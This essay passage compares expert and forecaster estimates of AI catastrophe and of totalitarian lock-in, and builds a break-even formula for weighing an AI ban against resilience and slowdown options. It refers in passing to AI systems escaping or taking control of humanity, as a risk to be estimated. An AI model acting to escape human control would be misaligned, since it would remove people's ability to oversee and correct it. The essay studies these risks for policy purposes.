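Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In one question, they asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is close to this report's definition of AI catastrophe. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it, with a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high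 estimates.

The question put no time limit on the risk. Another version covered only the next 100 years, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the mean answer as 14.4%. Either researchers think nearly all the danger will come within a century, or many of them paid little attention to the time limit.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the survey's wording encourages people to take the threat seriously. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that critics have misunderstood its methods and underrated how robust they are.

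The newest expert figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, which considered AI catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts the risk by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. These estimates include disasters that could leave most of humanity alive and free, but not a loss of control that kills no one.

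In a survey of national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more. 33% expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) reports that in March 2026 the average forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100. AI accounted for about three of those five percentage points.

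Individual estimates span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, the safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46% and Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the risk is effectively zero. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Amodei's 10–25% refers to something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation, which could include recoverable disasters.

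Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the leaders of MIRI and co-authors of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are nearly certain that humanity will go extinct if anyone builds superhuman AI. Someone who agrees but sees a 30% chance that nobody will build it should put the overall risk at about 70%.

### Putting the figures on a common period

If the yearly risk stays constant, a probability *P* over *T* years is equivalent to

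1 − (1 − *P*)^(100/*T*)

per century. Caplan's 5% over 1,000 years becomes 0.51%. The last column of the table uses this formula where the estimate has a suitable period.

| Who and when | Event | Period | Method | Estimate | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, 2008 | Totalitarian world government that lasts at least 1,000 years | Emerges within 1,000 years | One person's judgement | 5% | 0.5% |
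| 80,000 Hours, 2024 | Totalitarian rule entrenched indefinitely over all or much of the world | About 100 years | Product of three guesses | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | To 2120 | One person's judgement | 10% | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament, AI experts, 2023 | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | To 2100 | Group median | 3% | 4% |
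| The same tournament, superforecasters, 2023 | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | To 2100 | Group median | 0.38% | 0.5% |
| Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | Survey median | 5% | Not convertible |
| *The Economics of p(doom)*, citing Metaculus, 2026 | AI's share of extinction or near-extinction | To 2100 | Average of public forecasts | 3% | 4% |
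| Forecasting Research Institute panel, slow AI progress, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | To 2100 | Expert median | 2% | 3% |
| The same panel, rapid AI progress, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | To 2100 | Expert median | 10% | 13% |
| Hubinger, 2026, in Klainerman | Extinction | 10 years | One person's judgement | Over 10% | At least 10% |
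| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence by present methods | None given | Argument in a book | Near certainty | Not convertible |

The assumption of constant risk is doubtful for Caplan's figure. He expected world government to develop over centuries, which would put the risk for this century below 0.5%. But if AI gives rulers the means to entrench themselves within a few decades, much of the danger might come early. A world that got through those decades with secure free institutions might then be fairly safe from tyranny for the rest of the millennium.

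Let *w* be the share of the total risk that falls in the first 100 years. More exactly, *w* is the share of the yearly risks added up over the whole period. The chance of a lasting totalitarian government emerging in those years is

1 − 0.95^*w*.

If the risk is spread evenly over time, *w* is one tenth and the chance this century is 0.5%. If half the risk falls in the first century, the chance is 2.5%, and if four fifths does, it is 4%. If only a fiftieth does, the chance is 0.1%. Caplan's estimate is therefore compatible with a risk this century from about 0.1% to nearly 5%. Someone who thinks AI makes lock-in easier would also have reason to raise the 5%, since Caplan made that estimate when he had little worry about AI.

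AI forecasts have the same problem. In the rapid scenario, the 2026 panel's medians were 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, which imply a yearly risk of about 0.2% until the middle of the century and about 0.1% afterwards. Applying the formula to Hubinger's figure can be badly misleading. A constant 10% per decade would come to 65% over a century, but he may well think the coming decade is unusually dangerous, so the table gives only a minimum for him.

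### How much weight the numbers can bear

There are far more estimates for AI catastrophe than for totalitarian lock-in, but the catastrophe estimates are not independent. Aird warns that many of the people in his database had probably seen one another's estimates or discussed them at length. Ten researchers who share a mistaken assumption provide little more evidence than one. Christiano said of his earlier estimate in the database, which was about 10%, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

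Estimates depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's average estimate before the discussion was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend. Selection can also lower an average. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Some may have rejected arguments they had never studied, although people who study those arguments may do so because they already find them convincing.

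No group of forecasters has estimated the probability of the same totalitarian lock-in event, so we can't tell whether Caplan's estimate is unusually high or low. His 0.5% per century is close to 80,000 Hours' 0.3% largely by coincidence, because he counted only governments of the whole world, while 80,000 Hours also included regimes that rule a substantial part of it. The hundredfold revision of Clare's calculation also shows how easily such an estimate can change without any change in the world.

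Taken at face value, most group forecasts for AI catastrophe are several times higher than the estimates for lock-in. The exception is the superforecasters in the 2023 tournament, whose estimate of 0.5% per century equals Caplan's figure for lock-in. The comparison depends heavily on whose judgement people trust. Moderate evidence suggests that AI catastrophe is the more likely outcome, and it comes from asking many people about AI and very few about tyranny.

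The estimates also do not give the risks in a world without a ban, because an unconditional forecast already includes the forecaster's guess about whether governments will intervene. If Ord's 10% allowed for some chance that governments would stop dangerous AI, his estimate without a ban should be higher. Caplan's 5% likewise includes futures in which governments unite against some danger.

A few forecasts are conditional. The 2026 panel's figures differ by eight percentage points between slow and rapid AI progress, which suggests how much a successful slowdown might achieve. But AI might progress slowly because researchers ran out of ideas, without the data-centre inspections and penalties for smuggling that a ban would need. The slow scenario also describes AI only up to 2030, and progress could speed up later. Caplan's figures for genetic screening are closer to a comparison of policies,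 because he holds the technology fixed and changes only who controls it. Nobody has published a comparable pair of estimates for AI with and without a ban.

### A usable conditional forecast

To estimate both risks with and without a ban, researchers would first have to describe the ban exactly. For example, they could ask forecasters to assume that the United States and China ratify a treaty like the MIRI draft by the end of 2028, with the same limits on training, and that it covers both governments' military projects. In a second scenario the two countries would ratify no treaty, and a third could describe a managed slowdown. The same forecasters would estimate the probability of both AI catastrophe and totalitarian lock-in in every scenario, with the same end date, so that differences between groups did not distort the comparison.

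The conditions would need careful wording. Governments are most likely to adopt a ban after a frightening accident, and a world that has had such an accident is probably more dangerous to begin with. If forecasters compared worlds with and without a ban, the ban could look harmful because of the danger that prompted it. To avoid this, researchers could ask forecasters to imagine two worlds that are identical until the final ratification vote, which passes in one and fails in the other by a single vote.

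Lock-in also needs a definition that someone could check within a lifetime. Researchers might ask for the chance that by 2100 one government, or a group of governments acting together, has ruled at least 90% of the world's people for 25 years without tolerating any independent institutions. They could ask separately how likely such a regime would be to last another 1,000 years. For AI catastrophe, forecasters should give separate figures for extinction and permanent loss of control, because the tournament's definition covers only extinction.

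Nobody can score those answers soon, so the same people should also forecast nearer-term events. They could forecast whether police in any member country would use AI inspection records to prosecute a journalist or an opposition politician by 2035, and whether a government would postpone an election under powers it had claimed in order to enforce the ban. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks how many of the largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040 under different rates of AI progress. Asking this with and without a ban would take little extra work and would show whether experts expect enforcement to do more or less damage to democracy than the AI it prevents.

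## Combining probability, permanence and severity

Estimates of the risks of AI catastrophe and lock-in are not enough to decide whether to support an AI ban, even if every estimate is trusted. A ban would remove only part of the AI risk and change the totalitarian risk by an unknown amount. The tyranny might be temporary, and a ban would also give up whatever good superintelligence could do. A simple inequality can be used to compare these considerations.

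### A break-even formula

Let the loss from extinction be 1, and measure every other loss against it. The formula favours a ban when

*a* · *e* > *t* · (*q* · *s* + (1 − *q*) · *d*) + *c*

- *a* is the probability of AI catastrophe without a ban.
- *e* is the share of that probability that the ban removes.
- *t* is the totalitarian risk the ban adds: the chance of worldwide totalitarian rule with a ban, minus the chance without one.
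- *q* is the chance that such rule, once established, is permanent.
- *s* is the loss from permanent tyranny, relative to extinction.
- *d* is the loss from temporary tyranny, on the same scale.
- *c* is the value of the benefits forgone, also on that scale.

In the earlier expression *a* − *rb*, *a* stood for the risk from enforcement. The whole expression gave the change in the risk of lock-in, which is *tq* here.

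The left side is the expected loss that the ban prevents, and the right side is the expected loss that it causes. For simplicity, the formula treats every AI catastrophe as equal to extinction. It also adds the two risks as if they could not both happen, which is a reasonable approximation only when both are small.

Suppose that the ban halves the risk of AI catastrophe (*e* = 0.5), permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction (*s* = 1), temporary tyranny is 1% as bad (*d* = 0.01), and nobody loses anything by going without superintelligence (*c* = 0). If *a* is 10%, the left side is 0.05. If *q* is 5%, the bracket on the right is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.0595. Dividing 0.05 by 0.0595 gives 0.84, so the ban breaks even only if it adds about 84 percentage points of totalitarian risk. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

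| Risk of AI catastrophe without a ban (*a*) | Break-even *t* if 5% of such regimes are permanent | Break-even *t* if 50% are permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84 points | 9.9 points |
| 0.1% | 0.84 points | 0.099 points |

If *q* is 50%, adding 9.9 points of totalitarian risk would add about five points of lock-in risk, roughly 16 times 80,000 Hours' estimate of the total lock-in risk over the next century. Adding 0.099 points of totalitarian risk would add about a sixth of that estimate.

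Tightening a ban usually changes both *e* and *t*. If *a* is 10%, stricter inspections that raised *e* from 0.5 to 0.6 would prevent a further loss of 0.01. If *q* is 50%, that reduction would justify adding up to two percentage points of totalitarian risk.

If a ban kept powerful AI from would-be tyrants, *t* could be negative. With *q* still at 50%, a ban that lowered the chance of worldwide totalitarian rule by two percentage points would be worth having even if AI posed no danger of catastrophe, as long as *c* was below about 0.01. For someone who puts *a* at 0.1%, protection from tyranny would make up about 95% of the case for the ban.

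### What disputes about surveillance are often about

When *c* is zero, the break-even value of *t* is proportional to *a*. Suppose two people agree that a ban would add one percentage point of totalitarian risk and that half of such regimes would be permanent, which makes the expected harm about 0.005. If one puts *a* at 10% and the other at 0.1%, the first will think the benefit is ten times the harm and the second will think it is a tenth of the harm. Their disagreement is about *a*, and arguing about chip registers might not reveal it.

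People on opposite sides have made similar concessions. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the bar for state intervention should not be low, but that superintelligence "easily clears any reasonable bar". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Yet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they grant that such policies look appealing, and perhaps necessary, to anyone who expects superintelligence. They don't expect it themselves, or at least not in the form its critics fear. Caplan similarly says that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed.

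Yudkowsky and Soares put *a* very high, and they put *t* close to zero because they think a ban would make little difference to state power. Someone who saw a 30% chance that nobody would build superintelligence, and so put *a* at 70%, would still get a break-even *t* of 69 points with *q* at 50%. With *a* that high, arguments about inspectors hardly affect the verdict unless they show that the ban would fail.

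The campaign group ControlAI also puts *a* high and tries to keep *c* low. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour call for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence but oppose a ban on new data centres in the United States alone. A US-only ban would have a low *e*, because companies could build abroad or get more out of the computers they already have. They cite figures from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that training GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost about $43,000 originally, while training an equivalent model now costs $73. A US-only ban would also have a high *c*, because the country would lose computing power useful for science and defence. The international agreement they propose would take effect only once enough countries had joined.

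But Leahy and Alfour's enforcement proposals are broader than their prohibition. They suggest sanctions or trade embargoes against countries that automate too much of their economy or put general-purpose AI into military command systems. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary business and each other's armies, which would raise both *c* and *t*.

Kokotajlo also puts *a* high, but thinks *t* would be negative under Plan A. Caplan worried little about other catastrophes in 2008, which implies a low *a*, and his estimates for world government imply a high *t* for any ban that unites the world. Thiel also worries more about the world state. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, implies that *e* is negative. It mainly argues that a pause would make AI catastrophe more likely by weakening alignment research, making later progress more sudden and moving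 development to places with looser rules. It adds that enforcing a pause worldwide would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny.

Other critics doubt that *e* could be large. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that a moratorium would need every government and every computer company to comply. It also argues that the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union would not trust one another enough to stop, or let rivals inspect their best hardware and software. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more sympathetic. It argues that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would hold back AI considerably, but describes the feasibility of restraint in practice as uncertain, particularly between countries.

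Critics who say both that a ban is unenforceable and that its enforcement would lead to global tyranny need to explain how both can be true, since an agency too weak to find secret AI projects would probably be too weak to rule the world. Both could be true if governments respond to each failure by demanding more power, so that *t* keeps rising while *e* stays low. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something like this, because enforcement would require "increasingly draconian measures" as training costs fall.

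### The benefits a ban would give up

Setting *c* to zero makes a ban look better than it is. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. Safe superintelligence would cut death rates to those of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the launch raises average life expectancy when

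(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%.

Under the same assumptions, extinction would take 40 years of life from each living person, while safe superintelligence would give each of them another 1,360 years, or 34 times as much. For a permanent ban that removed the whole AI risk, *c* is therefore 34 · (1 − *a*). If *a* is 10%, *c* is about 31 and the benefit of the ban is only 0.1, so the ban fails by a wide margin even if it carries no risk of tyranny. Caplan reached a similar judgement about life extension in 2008. He thought it would make stable totalitarianism slightly more likely, but called it "madness" to force everyone to die of old age to avoid that risk.

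These results depend on counting only people who are already alive. If future generations count equally, extinction is a far greater loss and a delay matters much less. If a ban took ten years from a future of a million good years, *c* would be only 0.00001. Bostrom notes that in 2003 he showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile from this impersonal point of view if they reduced existential risk. Discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he said that he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people, all things considered, but that this view might be part of a more plausible one.

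A commenter there feared that people would quote the paper as general support for speeding up AI. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly favouring haste, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and thinks AI might kill him before he turns 65. On Bostrom's model, older people generally have more to gain from an early launch, but that won't reassure someone who thinks the launch will probably fail.

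A temporary ban gives up much less than a permanent one. Suppose a ten-year ban would halve the AI risk. With 40 years of remaining life expectancy and a constant death rate, about 22% of people alive today would die during the ban. The ban would still raise average life expectancy if the initial risk was above about 35%. In Bostrom's more detailed models, long delays are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety research advances at a moderate pace. If research is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little.

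These averages also leave out conflicts between people's interests. Someone who is seriously ill may have no hope of surviving without an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would generally favour a shorter delay, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But an early launch would impose the risk of death on everyone, including people who would rather wait.

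Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) judges delay by humanity's chance of survival instead of individual lifespans. Superintelligence might protect people from other dangers, such as nuclear war, so every year without it carries some risk. Suppose those dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year and superintelligence would remove them. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as another year reduces the AI risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. If research cuts the remaining AI risk by 5% a year, people should wait until it has fallen to about 2%. Starting from 10%, that would take a little over 30 years. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent, but a 30-year wait is still much longer than most of Bostrom's models justify.

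### Whether people could lift the ban

An AI ban might become permanent without anyone choosing that outcome. This complicates what seems a good argument for banning first and reconsidering later, which is that people can lift a ban but cannot undo extinction. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides past moratoriums on technology into those that authorities soon lifted and those that later became indefinite legal bans. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous were both temporary. Barnett puts the chance of an indefinite AI ban between 10% and 50%. He thinks such a ban would be much worse than a brief pause and would probably do more harm than good.

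Bostrom suggests that officials due to lift an AI ban could always prefer to wait a little longer, as a swimmer may keep putting off getting into cold water because the shock is immediate and the pleasure comes later. The ban could keep being extended even if each official's preferences stayed consistent over time. The people in charge would seldom be very old or very sick, so a delay of a few decades might suit them, and their successors could reason in the same way. Rival companies or countries would normally end such delays by going ahead, but a well-enforced worldwide ban would stop them.

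To include this possibility, let *p* be the chance that a temporary ban becomes permanent, and *k* the resulting loss as a fraction of the loss from extinction. This adds *pk* to the ban's harm, *c*. If *p* is 10% and *k* is 0.5, *pk* is 0.05, which cancels the whole benefit of the ban in the example where *a* is 10%. If *k* is 0.02, *pk* is only 0.002.

People disagree about *k* because they disagree about how well humanity could do without superintelligence. If ordinary science could eventually cure most diseases and AI below the legal limit remained available, *k* might be small. But if people needed superintelligence to realise most of their potential, a truly permanent ban might itself be an existential catastrophe. By Bostrom's account, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour a treaty with no time limit, seem to want people to build superintelligence after a very long delay, perhaps with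 the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

A ban that had lasted a century would still be easier to reverse than extinction. Each generation of free people would have another chance to repeal it, so *k* should be large only if something prevented them all from doing so. Totalitarian lock-in could prevent them, but the formula already includes that harm through *t*, so anyone who adds *pk* has to avoid counting it twice.

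### Endless tyranny and extinction

Setting *s* to 1 assumes permanent tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction. Caplan warned against treating totalitarianism as the smaller danger just because most people survive it, as they did under the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. He suggested an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, and quoted the passage in *1984* in which a torturer promises a world of ever-increasing pain. 80,000 Hours agrees that a perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction, or possibly worse.

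Suppose the same number of people would live under the tyranny as in a free future, and for equally long. Let *v* be the average value of their lives on a scale where 1 is the average life in freedom and 0 is a life neither better nor worse than never existing. Then *s* is 1 − *v*. If life under the regime were a fifth as good as life in freedom, *s* would be 0.8. If it were as bad as a free life is good, *v* would be −1 and *s* would be 2.

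Caplan accepted the objection that a permanent regime might not be very cruel if it could make people docile. Whether that would lower *s* depends on what makes a life good. Someone who cares mainly about suffering might find such a world tolerable, while someone who values independent thought might consider it nearly as great a loss as extinction.

Another reason for caution is that people tend to underestimate how much others value living in bad conditions. In a study by Tsevat and colleagues that Bostrom cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf expected them to give up more. This is only weak evidence about tyranny, since hospitals try to relieve suffering and a torturer tries to cause it. But it suggests that outsiders should hesitate before judging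 other people's lives to be worse than nothing.

Raising *s* makes a ban harder to justify. If *a* is 10%, *q* is 50% and the other values stay the same, doubling *s* from 1 to 2 lowers the break-even *t* from 9.9 points to about five. Raising *s* to 10 lowers it to about one point. These are large changes, but a hundredfold disagreement about *a* has a larger effect.

Setting *d* at 0.01 may be reasonable for someone who thinks mostly about the distant future. Someone who cares only about people alive today would set it much higher, because a tyranny that lasted 60 years could ruin most of their remaining lives, and another 1,000 years of it would make little difference to them. If *d* were 0.2, with *a* at 10% and *q* at 5%, the break-even *t* would fall from 84 points to about 21. Most of the expected loss from tyranny would then come from temporary regimes, so evidence that lock-in is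 unlikely would be much less reassuring.

The AI side of the comparison has a similar problem. The loss might be much less than 1 if people lost control to AI systems that treated them well, or more than 1 if the systems kept them alive in misery.

### Objections to the calculation

Narayanan and Kapoor reject using calculations like these to set AI policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Nobody has comparable records or rules for AI catastrophe, so the probabilities are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. A policy's effects are also uncertain, and a restriction meant to reduce catastrophic risk might increase it.

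This objection is strong against anyone who puts a single number in each place and treats the result as a verdict, but weaker against using the formula to find out which assumptions a verdict depends on. A government that declines to ban superintelligence is also judging its dangers, even if it writes down no probabilities. The two computer scientists would have it look for policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if its main assumptions prove wrong. Both a strict ban and doing nothing have difficulty meeting that standard, because a ban could do great harm if *a* is very low and doing nothing could be disastrous if *a* is high.

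Some people also refuse to trade liberty against probabilities at all. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in a liberal democracy the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They say many scholars opposed California's AI safety bill because they thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority. One could add a term to *c* for breaking this principle, but it is unclear how anyone would measure it. No finite number would be right for someone who treats the principle as a firm limit on what governments may do.

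In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom thought that most people, even those deeply suspicious of surveillance, would presumably accept much more of it if it was truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. That is probably right, but reasonable people disagree about whether an AI ban is truly necessary, so Narayanan and Kapoor's principle would still apply.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats an intervention as more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. An AI ban would act on anticipated harm, but it is less clear whether it would burden people who aren't responsible. A company that makes a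 chatbot is not responsible for a terrorist who misuses it, but a company that builds a superintelligence it can't control would be causing the danger itself. A treaty that a legislature debated and ratified would need less justification than the same restrictions imposed by emergency decree.

Another objection is that multiplying guesses by enormous stakes can justify almost anything. If *s* were 1,000, with *a* at 10% and *q* at 5%, a ban would fail if it added 0.1 points of totalitarian risk. Someone else could reverse the verdict by imagining an AI catastrophe 1,000 times worse than extinction. Without evidence for either multiplier, the result would depend on which outcome people imagined to be worse.

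The formula avoids part of this problem. Extinction and permanent tyranny would both destroy roughly the same future, so the size of that future cancels out when the two are compared. It doesn't cancel for *d* and *c*, which become smaller as the imagined future gets larger. Someone who expects trillions of future people could end up treating a century of worldwide terror, or millions of deaths from curable diseases, as negligible. A sensible check is to repeat the calculation counting only the next few generations. If a ban looks good in both versions, the case for it doesn't depend on speculation about the distant future.

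### Options meant to reduce both risks

Measures against one AI danger can make another worse. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, describes this as a tension between control and distribution. Some dangers are reasons to restrict frontier models to governments or trusted companies, while the danger of concentrated power is a reason to spread AI widely and make it more transparent. A fixed-term ban, a managed slowdown and a policy of resilience deal with this tension by changing different terms of the formula.

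| Option | Share of AI risk removed (*e*) | Totalitarian risk added (*t*) | Benefits forgone (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended ban | High if countries obey it | Grows as enforcement becomes more intrusive | Highest, especially if nobody can lift it |
| Fixed-term ban | Depends on what people learn during the ban | Lower if the enforcers disband on time | Limited to the delay, if the ban ends |
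| Managed slowdown | Depends on the ceiling and on safety research | Possibly negative if it spreads power | Lower, because AI keeps improving |
| Resilience | High for some misuse, uncertain for loss of control | Near zero or negative | Near zero |

A fixed-term ban mainly reduces *c* and *t*. Its *e* depends on how people use the time. If the danger is 10% when the ban begins and 5% when it ends, *e* is 0.5. If researchers learn nothing, the ban only postpones the danger and *e* is zero. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the ban, *e* could even be negative, because developers might make a sudden and less controllable leap when the ban ended. Bostrom adds that a premature pause could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it mattered.

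He thinks a pause would be most useful late, once developers have a system close to full superintelligence that they can test but have not deployed widely. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A late pause would achieve more safety per year, which means a higher *e* for the same *c*. But developers would have to get close to the dangerous system before they stopped, and anyone who thinks they couldn't test it safely will not want them to get that far.

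How a pause comes about also affects *t*. If the leading company used up its lead on safety work, nobody would need to build an enforcement system, but Bostrom estimates that current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium that exempted national security could move AI work into the military and make a coup easier. An international ban without such exemptions might avoid this, but he thinks enforcing it could eventually lead to global totalitarianism. He suggests that the United States and China might instead agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

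A managed slowdown lowers *c* further, because people can keep using and improving AI below the ceiling. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of". If it gave researchers time to solve alignment and spread power, as its designers intend, it would raise *e* and make *t* negative. But Plan A still ends with superintelligence in 2040, so its *e* depends on whether ten extra years are enough. The plan could also have a large positive *t* if governments kept its controls and dropped the measures meant to spread power.

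Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Governments would protect what people might attack with powerful AI instead of trying to keep it out of everyone's hands. For example, laboratories that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, and hospitals and power companies could use AI to find weaknesses in their own computers. Other measures include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, support for a free press, and rules requiring developers of high-stakes systems to disclose more.

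These measures keep *t* and *c* low because they restrict few people and leave the benefits of AI available. They might even make *t* negative by strengthening the institutions that a dictator would have to overcome. They would still work if a model leaked, whereas a policy of restricting access could fail all at once. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reliance on a few models to the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, which allowed a single worm to infect computers everywhere.

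The best evidence for resilience comes from cybersecurity. The later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding many software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders used them too, and they became a standard part of protecting software. Teenagers sometimes brought down major websites during the transition, but companies could repair their systems and learn from the attacks. That may not be possible if a superintelligence escapes control, so success against computer worms is weak evidence about *e* for that danger.

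Resilience also requires many agencies, companies and local governments to act, which is harder than restricting a few AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the United States has done little of this work so far. They warn that governments that continue to neglect it may later have to resort to more burdensome and less effective restrictions.

Comparing a ban with resilience, instead of with doing nothing, changes the break-even point. Suppose resilience would remove 10% of the AI risk with no other downside, while a ban would remove 50%. The ban's advantage is then 0.4*a*. With *q* at 50%, the totalitarian risk it could add before losing that advantage falls from 9.9 points to 7.9 if *a* is 10%, and from 0.099 to 0.079 if *a* is 0.1%. If resilience worked as well as the ban, no added totalitarian risk would be acceptable. If resilience did nothing to stop a superintelligence from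 taking control, the original figures would hardly change for someone who fears that outcome most.

Most resilience measures are compatible with a ban. The exceptions are releasing open models, promoting competition between AI companies and dividing regulation among several authorities. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these cautiously because they could make a superintelligence harder to control. They also want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. Governments could reverse a competition policy or merge regulators, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.
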